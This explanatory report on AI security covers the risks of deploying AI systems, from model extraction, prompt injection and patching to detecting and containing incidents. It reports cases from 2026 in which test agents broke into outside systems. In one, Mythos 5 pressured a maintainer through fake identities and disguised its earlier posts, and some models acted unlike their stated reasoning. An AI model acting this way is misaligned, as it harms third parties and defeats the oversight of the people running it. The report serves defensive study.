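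Black Kite sells continuous monitoring of suppliers, so it benefits from alarm about them, and several insurers use its data to decide whom to cover. Its caveats are unusually frank for a company with that incentive. Its figures may be most useful for choosing which suppliers to question, though customers can't always get answers. According to a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, buyers may have neither the contractual power nor the technical information to check companies further up the chain.

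### Extracting a model through ordinary questions

Anyone who can send questions to a model can learn something about how it was made, even if its developer keeps the weights secret and secures every server.

An attacker can copy a model's abilities by sending it many prompts, saving the answers and training another model to reproduce them. Training adjusts the copy's weights to make the original model's answer to each prompt as likely as possible. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The attacker doesn't obtain the original weights, and the copy usually falls short of the original, but it can acquire valuable skills for much less than they cost to develop.

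In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Limiting each account's use would therefore do little unless the developer could also tell that the accounts belonged together. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders can't easily check its accusation because it depends on Anthropic's own records. But US agencies had also warned of Chinese firms extracting advanced models, according to a headline on the site that published Paganini's article.

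Intermediary servers make this kind of copying harder to trace. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru found more than 10,000 servers forwarding requests to AI services and hiding the requests' origin. Businesses also use such servers to save money by storing answers to repeated questions, so developers can't simply block them all.

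System prompts are easier to extract because the whole prompt is in the model's input. An attacker can ask the model to repeat, translate or summarise everything above the user's message. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but these refusals are no more reliable than the models' resistance to prompt injection. OWASP, which lists system prompt leakage among its 2025 risks, advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. The retailer would lose little if a leaked prompt only told its assistant to be polite, but it could lose a lot if the prompt contained a database password or the largest refund that staff may approve.

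Training data can leak because models memorise some of the text they learn from, especially text that appears many times. An attacker can supply the beginning of a passage and ask the model to continue it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this on commercial models. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after getting around its safeguards. They recovered only about 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

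The internet contains many copies of a famous novel, so these results don't mean that a model would reveal a private letter it saw once. Fine-tuning can be riskier for an operator because the model may train on the same small dataset several times. If the retailer fine-tuned a model on past correspondence and put the model on its website, a patient visitor might recover customers' names or addresses. Removing personal details before training would prevent this more reliably than telling the model to keep them private.

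### Tools that staff adopt without approval

These openings are harder to manage when the operator doesn't know they exist. Employees often start using AI tools without asking, a practice security specialists call shadow AI. A salesperson might paste a customer list into a free chatbot, or connect a meeting transcriber to a work calendar with a couple of clicks. If the retailer's staff added three such tools to the five approved ones, each with access to the same six systems, the retailer would have 18 more access relationships that nobody was tracking.

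Staff can also publish whole applications. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that researchers found 35,578 apps built with the AI model Grok that anyone could open without signing in. Some exposed internal data from 32 organisations, including the social network X. Many of the others may have been harmless or deliberately public. But an employee can now create an internal app by describing it in a sentence, then share the link, when this used to require a programmer who might have thought to add a login.

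An AI tool can leak data without an attacker. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the settings stored in the computer's environment and exposed working passwords. An approved assistant could do the same, but a security team can at least restrict what it can read.

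Surveys suggest that the problem is common, though they don't measure it precisely. IBM's 2025 report on data breaches found that one in five organisations had suffered a breach involving shadow AI, and that breaches cost about $670,000 more on average at organisations that used it heavily. Shadow AI may not explain the whole difference, because these organisations may also have had weaker security in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites the same report's finding that 13% of organisations reported AI-related breaches, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Without the equivalent figure for organisations that had no breach, this is weak evidence that missing controls lead to breaches, since almost all organisations may lack them.

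A company that bans unapproved tools can easily enforce only part of the ban. An administrator can usually stop employees from connecting new services to company accounts without permission, which would keep the transcriber out of the calendar. But employees can still copy text into a chatbot on their own phones, where the company can't see it. People adopt these tools because they save time, so a ban probably works better when the company also offers an approved tool that does the same job.

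## Why is it hard to keep a released system secure?

Even an operator that knows about every AI tool its staff use has to keep those tools secure as people find new flaws. Some flaws are in ordinary code, which a programmer can patch. Others are in how a model behaves, and a developer can usually only make attacks that exploit them less likely to work. Both kinds of fix take time to reach the people who need them, and attackers can move faster.

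### Patching code and correcting a model

A software patch changes known lines of code. The programmer can check that the exploit works on the old version and fails on the new one, then test whether the rest of the program still works.

The malicious email to the retailer's assistant doesn't exploit a faulty line of code that developers could correct. They can train the model further, filter its inputs, or reword its instructions. Each of these may stop the original email, but a different wording may still work, and testers can try only the wordings they think of. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work on another try. To be 95% confident that an attack works less than 0.1% of the time, testers would need to see about 3,000 independent attempts fail in a row.

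The correction can also break something that worked. Suppose a customer writes, "Please ignore my last message and send the table to my new address." A model trained to disregard such phrases might send the table to the old address. These side effects are hard to avoid because training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks.

Training AI agents on more attacks doesn't always make them more secure. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more prompt injection attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated, so its size is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

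Patches to ordinary software sometimes fail too. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. According to Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33309*, a patch to Langflow, the agent-building tool, added a check on file names where the program receives web requests, but names in one kind of upload bypassed it. A logged-in attacker could therefore still write files anywhere on the server. The programmers could then at least see that the storage code itself lacked a check, whereas nobody can point to the equivalent code in a language model.

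### The ChatGPT fix that a simple change defeated

In June 2025, the security company Radware told OpenAI about ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An attacker sent the victim an email with instructions in tiny or white-on-white text. When ChatGPT read the inbox, it followed the instructions and sent private Gmail data to the attacker, without the victim clicking anything. OpenAI patched the flaw in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

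ShadowLeak made ChatGPT add stolen data to a web address and then open that address. OpenAI then told ChatGPT to open addresses only exactly as supplied, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, an Ars Technica article from January 2026. This stopped ShadowLeak, but Radware revived the attack with a simple change and called the new version ZombieAgent. ZombieAgent could also plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory, according to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*. OpenAI responded with another restriction on which addresses ChatGPT may open.

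The first fix closed one route out of the system but left the model just as likely to follow the hidden text. Paul's page of alphabet links got around Anthropic's similar rule for Claude in July 2026. Pascal Geenens of Radware calls such guardrails "a quick fix to stop a specific attack". They are still worth having because each one blocks a method that worked. But customers should take a supplier's announcement that it has fixed a prompt injection attack to mean only that the known version no longer works.

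### Copies that a fix doesn't reach

A developer can replace a model on its own servers for every customer at once, but if it publishes the weights, it can't update the copies people have downloaded. It can release a corrected version, but users have to hear about it and choose to switch. It could change the licence or ask people to delete the old file, but it probably doesn't know who most of them are. Anyone who runs their own copy can also leave out filters, so filters don't solve the problem.

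Fine-tuned models are even harder to correct. Suppose the retailer fine-tuned version 1 of an open-weight model on its own correspondence, and the laboratory then released version 1.1 with better resistance to prompt injection. Fine-tuning has altered version 1's weights throughout, so the retailer can't just install the update. It would normally have to repeat the fine-tuning on version 1.1 and test the result. Another firm that built on the retailer's model would have to wait for the retailer's new version and then redo its own work. If nobody recorded which model a firm's own model was built from, the firm might not know that the fix applied to it.

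Old software also stays in use. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch for programs on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. But a company can usually list its software versions and install the patch without rebuilding the program.

Operators of hosted models sometimes postpone fixes on purpose. Many suppliers offer dated versions of a model, and an operator can pin one, which means its software keeps requesting that version until somebody changes the setting. The retailer might do this because it tested its refund instructions on that version and wants the behaviour to stay the same, but it also keeps that version's weaknesses.

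If the retailer always takes the newest version instead, it gets corrections sooner, but the assistant's behaviour can change before the retailer has tested it. A model that follows instructions more carefully might write better replies but also follow a hidden instruction that the old model missed. Even if the retailer pins a model, the supplier may change the filters around it. The retailer can return to an older version in an emergency only if the supplier still offers it.

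### Drift, retraining and retirement

A system can also become less secure even if nobody changes it. The retailer's fraud detector was trained on past refund claims. As products change and fraudsters try new stories, fewer claims resemble its training data, and it makes more mistakes. This problem, called drift, has no CVE record or patch. The retailer may be unable to tell from the error rate alone whether customers have changed or an attacker has found a kind of claim that gets through.

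The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, which brings back the risks of development. If the retailer labels every approved claim as genuine, a fraudster who got 50 false claims approved has also supplied 50 poisoned examples for the next round of training. Retraining can also weaken earlier corrections because it changes the same weights, so the retailer has to repeat its old security tests each time, along with any new ones. The retailer also cannot count on clean data to remove a backdoor, since Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived two further stages of training.

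Eventually the supplier will retire the model. If the model is hosted, the retailer has to move to a different one by the supplier's deadline, whether or not it has finished testing the replacement. An open-weight model keeps running after its developer stops correcting it, so the retailer has no deadline for replacing it.

Switching off a system, the end-of-life stage in ETSI's standard, also takes work. The retailer would have to cancel the assistant's access tokens, delete stored prompts and dispose of any fine-tuned weights. Those weights may contain memorised customer details, which would remain there even if the retailer deleted its customer database.

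### Twenty hours to an attack, weeks to a patch

Flaws in the ordinary code of AI tools are easier to fix, but operators may have very little time to do so. On 17 March 2026, GitHub published an advisory for CVE-2026-33017, the Langflow flaw that let outsiders run code without a password. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attempt to exploit it reached one of the company's decoy servers within 20 hours. No exploit code was public, so the attackers had probably worked from the advisory's description.

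That first attempt only checked whether the server was vulnerable. The first theft of data came shortly before the 25-hour mark, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026). Sysdig, which sells tools that detect such attacks, told SC Media that these were real attackers because they downloaded further malicious programs, which researchers don't normally do. The servers they attacked were decoys, so the timeline doesn't show when the first real company lost data. Sysdig set up the decoys only after the advisory appeared, so attackers may have reached other servers sooner.

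Langflow operators couldn't simply install the fix. SC Media urged users to update to version 1.9.0, but *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* (Engelberg and Ouzan, 2026) reports that it still had no official release on 26 March. GitHub's advisory database and the US National Vulnerability Database both listed the earlier version 1.8.2 as safe, but Engelberg and Ouzan, researchers at the software company JFrog, found that a public exploit worked against it. An operator who installed the version listed as fixed could therefore still have been exposed nine days after disclosure. The exploit failed against a test build of 1.9.0, which the researchers recommended in the meantime.

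Most organisations take much longer than nine days to patch a flaw. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches covered more than 13,000 organisations and flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The median time to fully patch one of these flaws was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%, so the median presumably leaves out the many that were not fully fixed. The study drew on more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Sysdig cites a shorter median patch time of about 20 days, but even that is 24 times as long as the attackers took.

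| Interval | Typical length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow advisory to the first attack on a decoy | 20 hours (one case) | Sysdig |
| CVE record to CISA's listing as exploited | 2–5 days (yearly medians) | Lbath and colleagues |
| Detection of an exploited flaw to a full patch | 43 days (median) | Verizon, from CyberScoop |
| Private report to the vendor's fix | 96–119 days (yearly medians) | Lbath and colleagues |

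Langflow was attacked faster than most software, partly because the exploit needed just one web request. The 2–5 days reported by Lbath and colleagues covers only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the record, so it leaves out flaws that attackers were slow to exploit or never exploited. But CISA lists a flaw only after an attack, so the attacks began sooner than the table suggests.

It is less clear that AI has made attackers faster. The median time to CISA's listing has stayed in the same range every year since 2022. The security firm Mandiant found that the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023, but that was before language models were finding flaws in real software. Demonstrations suggest this time could fall further. A patch shows attackers which code was faulty, and Claude Mythos Preview has built working browser exploits from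 public patches within hours. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of this in the attack records so far, and say the records can't show whether that is because defenders are coping or because attackers have yet to use the technology widely.

### The backlog in Anthropic's ledger

Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if someone fixes them. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and tracks the open-source flaws in a public ledger. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, the people who look after the software. The ledger covers open-source software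 in general, such as the Linux kernel and the network tool Wireshark, so these are not counts of flaws in AI systems.

About 400 of the 4,866 flaws probably already have a patch, which leaves roughly 4,450 without one. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard lists 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers and 629 patched. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, but only 217 of them are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Since 217 and 4,866 add up to almost exactly the number reported, the 4,866 probably include the other patched flaws.

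VulnCheck also criticises Anthropic because the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November. But Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 reported for September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so fixes continued, though slowly. More than half of the reported flaws entered the ledger after early September, so many maintainers may have had less time than a fix usually takes.

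Maintainers have reason to complain that they must check many of the reported flaws themselves. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It sent thousands of unreviewed reports directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. By Lbath and colleagues' count, maintainers had fixed the flaws in 25% of the reports that an outside security firm had checked first, and in 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly.

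Maintainers struggled with bulk reports even before language models. Syzbot, an older automated tool for finding bugs in the Linux kernel, sent 8,387 reports between 2019 and 2023, and 26% led to a fix within 90 days. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system whose operators send fewer, more carefully selected reports, had a fix rate of 94%. The two programs reported different kinds of flaws, so selection may not explain the whole difference. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the debate, but its figures and Anthropic's both show far more reports than fixes.

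### A national database that no longer analyses everything

Operators must also work out which published flaws affect them. Many rely on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. Scanning software can use those lists to match flaws to the programs a company runs.

On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to analyse every record and would concentrate on priority ones, including flaws that attackers are known to use. The rest still appear in the database, labelled "Lowest Priority". NIST also took nearly all older unanalysed records off its schedule, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting organisation has given one. NIST's Harold Booth said, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment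 for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). NIST had analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but that pace would have covered well under half of the records published in 2026.

NIST's announcement names no AI libraries, so it is unclear whether common ones fall within the priority group. A flaw in one would qualify once CISA listed it as exploited, as CISA had done with CVE-2026-33017 by 26 March, but attackers would already be using it by then. Before that, the library would have to meet another criterion, such as NIST's definition of critical software. Users can also email NIST to request an analysis, but this helps only if they already know about the flaw.

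Operators still have CVE records and suppliers' advisories, and NIST's analysis could be wrong, as it was about which version of Langflow was safe. But a small firm that depended on the database now has to do more of the analysis itself or pay someone else to do it.

### How much AI helps with repairs

AI can both find flaws and write fixes for them. Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. They also found that Google's Chrome team took a median of 16–26 days to fix flaws whose reports credited an AI system, compared with 36–45 days for outside reports in general in 2026. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies were repairing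 their own code, so they didn't have to persuade an outside maintainer to act.

The quality of AI-written patches is less certain. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex flaws. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The sample was small and limited to difficult flaws, and developers have released stronger models since. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, looks much better, with only 0.53% of its fixes later withdrawn, but this rate may miss incomplete fixes. A partner would withdraw a fix that broke something, but might never notice one that left another way to exploit the flaw.

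More fixes needn't mean more work for operators. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises a forecast from FIRST, an international association of security teams. According to the forecast, suppliers were putting more fixes into each update but not releasing updates more often. An update with 50 fixes may take no longer to install than one with ten. The number of flaws that attackers were known to use had also stayed largely flat.

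A supplier can update a hosted model for everyone, so customers don't have to find and install patches. But customers also can't patch the model themselves, so they all stay exposed until the supplier acts. OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix the ShadowLeak vulnerability. A researcher at Adversa found a way to make xAI's Grok leak users' chats and personal information, and SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that the attack still worked in August, two months after xAI learned of it.

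## Why are AI security incidents hard to detect and investigate?

Security researchers reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI and the Grok flaw to xAI. Attackers won't report the flaws they use, so the operator has to notice the attack and find out what happened while the evidence still exists. Detection and investigation are both harder when the attack is ordinary text and the system has permission to take the harmful action.

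### How ready are organisations?

The researchers for the 2024 assessment commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology invited 17 organisations to interviews. The seven eventual interviewees were five clients of Grant Thornton and two academic experts. None of the clients had a response plan for incidents affecting AI systems. Only one, a global bank, used AI beyond standard tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. The bank assumed its existing software for preventing data leaks would flag a serious leak, but had never tested this.

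Five clients of one firm can't represent British business, and most of them had little AI to plan for. The IBM report that found AI-related breaches at 13% of organisations had a much larger sample. The Ponemon Institute, sponsored by IBM, studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind. Another 8% of them didn't know whether a breach had affected their AI. The true share may be higher than 13%, since an organisation that missed such a breach would probably have answered no.

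Some firms lack even a general incident response plan that they could adapt for AI. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), cites a 2024 survey in which few small and medium-sized Japanese companies had set up emergency procedures for security incidents of any kind.

More direct evidence comes from India, where the national computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned in October 2026 that AI companies' models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The models had read business records, including personal data. According to CERT-In's *Advisories*, none of the organisations had noticed, and all the cases came to light because the AI companies reviewed their own records and reported the intrusions. The cases show that an agent can read confidential records without the owner noticing. They can't establish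 how often victims miss such intrusions, because an organisation that caught an agent itself and kept quiet would not appear among them.

### Attacks that look like ordinary work

Security teams find many intrusions by looking for breaks in routine. If a thief uses a password stolen from one of the retailer's employees, the login may come from an unfamiliar computer at three in the morning, and the employee can confirm that they were asleep. The malicious email leaves different traces:

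| | Stolen employee password | Assistant manipulated by an email |
|---|---|---|
| How the attack arrives | A login that the employee didn't make | A message to the public inbox |
| Account and computer | The employee's account, often on an unfamiliar computer | The assistant's own account on its usual server |
| Database log | Searches that may not fit the employee's job | Customer lookups like those for any other reply |
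| Who can confirm it | The employee | Nobody, because the model's own account is unreliable |
| Clearest evidence | Login records | The text of the email and the reply |

The contrast has exceptions. A careful thief may work during office hours from the employee's own laptop, and a manipulated assistant may do something conspicuous, such as making fifty lookups for a single reply. The retailer could set an alarm for that without analysing any text, but an attacker who wanted only one person's address would not trigger it.

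The retailer could also use a detector to scan every email, but real attacks are rare enough that most of its alerts would be false. Suppose 10,000 emails arrive in a week and five are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce four or five correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Staff would read roughly 23 flagged emails for each real attack they found, and after a few weeks of mostly ordinary customer complaints, they might stop reading closely.

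Even when staff notice a problem, they may not suspect the assistant. Japan AISI notes that organisations often detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and connect it to AI only after analysing the cause. A team investigating leaked addresses could spend days checking passwords and servers before anyone thought to read the email.

### Who noticed when agents reached outside systems?

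In 2026, several organisations discovered that AI agents had acted against outside systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. These cases are useful because the testers had far better records than most operators and should have been well placed to notice software exceeding its authority. They can't show how often a prompt injection goes unnoticed, because nobody had manipulated the agents and the testers had switched off safeguards that released models normally have.

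OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, from a combination of signals in its monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real warnings from noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but the company didn't know which model the agent used.

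OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. It made the connection after asking Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in its investigation and learning that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI had received earlier warnings, but staff had trouble working out what they meant, so more alerts might not have helped. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. Responders traced a 27 June alert from a monitoring tool to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert revealed a serious compromise of an internal service, and OpenAI took the service offline. Incident response leaders still didn't realise the significance of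 messages that agents had been leaving for one another, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model received, wrote and did, and announced three incidents on 30 July. The earliest dated from April, and the organisations affected had not noticed, according to the US law firm Lowenstein. The search relied on AI agents and missed some transcripts. Anthropic did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August, when it was collecting files for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

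Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude was checking other Claude models and may share some of their blind spots.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed its incident sooner. On 28 July, its security team received an alert that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had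 begun three days earlier. The test itself had no real-time monitoring, and the alert came from general security monitoring. A less conspicuous agent might therefore have continued for longer.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test with automated scans and human experts, and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

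### Establishing who was responsible

The victims in these cases could not identify the responsible organisation by themselves. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and reconstructed the intrusion, but only OpenAI had the records that linked those actions to its test. The Indian organisations depended on the AI companies in the same way. If the agent's operator is a criminal or keeps no transcripts, the victim may never learn who was responsible.

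This also gives the operator a lot of control over the investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of the Hugging Face incident from 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover the break-in but not the earlier warnings or OpenAI's discovery of the connection, so OpenAI's own account is the main source for how it handled them.

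Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, covering transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and letting employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts of AISI's incident, and AISI is also giving METR access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two teams discussed their findings as they worked. Any conclusions they share are therefore weaker confirmation than matching results from two entirely separate investigations would be.

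### Why it is hard to reconstruct what a model did

Programmers investigate an ordinary bug by trying to reproduce it, but this works less well with a language model because its answers vary from run to run. Suppose an injection works 10% of the time. If the retailer replays the email 20 times, the chance that the injection fails every time and looks harmless is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the injection works 1% of the time, that chance is 82%.

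The retailer also has to replay the email on the same system, but by the time it investigates, the laboratory may have changed the model or its filters, an employee may have edited the customer's record, and the assistant may have stored new memories. Japan AISI lists low reproducibility among the main obstacles to finding the root cause of an AI incident, along with the opacity of models and their dependence on outside data and services.

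A single run can give a misleading picture of how a model behaves. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. Investigators then restarted it from points in the original transcript, and in most of these reruns it kept attacking. The original transcript alone would have made the model look more cautious than it was. An investigator with only the reruns might have wrongly concluded that the original attack went further.

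Asking the model to explain itself can be misleading too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it about the situation.

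After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to three runs out of 25. Five of the six other models also often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, however, only three of the seven models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. An operator who questioned a model after an incident could therefore get a sensible answer that was little help in predicting what the model would do.

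The reasoning a model writes while it works is closer to the event, but it can also mislead people. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement after a fuller investigation found that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements.

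Monitoring software can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Customers may also not see the full reasoning. According to Lowenstein, AISI's first report relied on summaries of the reasoning provided through the model companies' services, and AISI warned that these summaries might be less faithful than the original. AISI had the full text for the later study.

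### What records an investigator needs

Lowenstein recommends that a company pick one important task that an agent does and try to reconstruct it from records alone. If the retailer did this for the leak of fifty addresses, it would need most of the following:

| Record | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| The full input to the model, including the email and retrieved records | Did the email contain hidden instructions? |
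| Every tool call and its result | Whose records did the assistant open, and where did it send them? |
| Model version, settings and filters | Can the retailer test the same system again? |
| The account or token behind each action | Did the assistant do this, or someone using its login? |
| Staff approvals | Did an employee see the reply before it went out? |
| Changes to stored memories | Had an earlier message planted false information? |
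| Changes to prompts, tools and permissions | Did the problem start with an update? |

The retailer also needs to keep these records where the agent can't alter them. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the AISI incident, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Other agents reused accounts it had left behind, so an account name alone would not have shown which run was responsible. Giving each agent its own identity would make its actions easier to trace, provided agents could not use one another's credentials.

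The records can also be hard to analyse. Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse the intruder's 17,000 actions, but commercial services refused because the material contained real attack commands. It therefore ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days. Using its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

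The cost of storage is unlikely to be the main reason the retailer keeps incomplete records. If each reply takes five calls to the model, each with 20,000 tokens of input, and a token is about four characters, complete records take up roughly 400 kilobytes per reply. At 10,000 replies a week, that is about 200 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Securing the records, making them searchable and paying people to examine them costs more. Storage would also be a significant cost for a company with thousands of times as much traffic.

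Privacy is a stronger reason to delete the records, which contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. Security can justify keeping some of it, but a company has to decide how much and for how long. A large store of old prompts also attracts thieves, as the theft of support requests from Cloudflare showed. If the retailer keeps nothing and has chosen a supplier's Zero Data Retention setting, the supplier shouldn't have a copy either.

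The retailer could keep the full text for a few weeks and a smaller record of tool calls, accounts and model versions for longer, but it would then lose the text of any attack it discovered late. Anthropic found its January incident in August. A company that deleted everything after 90 days would have had no records of the incident left to examine by then.

### Attack, malfunction or bad update?

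Suppose a retailer's AI assistant sends one customer's address to another. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in an email, or the model may have confused two customers called Smith. The retailer may also have updated the lookup tool the day before, so that it now returns every customer with the same surname. The reply could be identical in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. Blocking the email's sender, for example, wouldn't repair the tool.

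With good records, the retailer could test these explanations separately. It could replay the conversation with and without the suspicious passage in the email, then with the old version of the tool. If the address leaked in 14 of 20 runs with the passage and in none of 20 without it, the passage almost certainly contributed. This wouldn't prove malice, because a genuine customer might have written a clumsy request to send something to a relative. More than one explanation could also be true, since an update can allow an attack to succeed.

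Investigators of the 2026 incidents had to separate causes in much the same way. At AISI, a misconfigured prompt sometimes led the agent to conclude that it couldn't finish the task within the rules. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the misconfiguration can't fully explain the behavior. In Anthropic's tests, a setup error connected agents to the internet even though their instructions said they had no access. The incidents probably would not have happened without that error, but it doesn't explain why the models kept going when they saw signs that the targets were real.

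Anthropic used reruns to look for that explanation. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that the mistaken assumption was a large part of the problem. In a different incident, Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour as the signs of a real target grew stronger, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

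Anthropic also searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The retailer can't inspect the training of a model it rents, so it could usually establish, at most, which input or change set off the failure.

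## Why is the damage hard to contain and repair?

Once the retailer knows that its assistant has sent out fifty customers' addresses, it has to stop the leak, remove the cause and repair the harm. Security teams call these steps containment, eradication and recovery, and take them after any breach. They can be harder with an AI system because other work may depend on the model, another company may control it, and nobody can find the fault in the model's weights and delete it.

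### Stopping the system

After an ordinary breach, a security team can disconnect an infected laptop or lock a stolen account while everyone else keeps working. Japan AISI argues that containing a breach is harder with AI because a system's behaviour depends on its model, data and outside services together, so the team may not know which part to stop. For example, a customer support system might draw on a document that mistakenly includes personal information. If the operator can't isolate that document, it may have to shut down the whole system.

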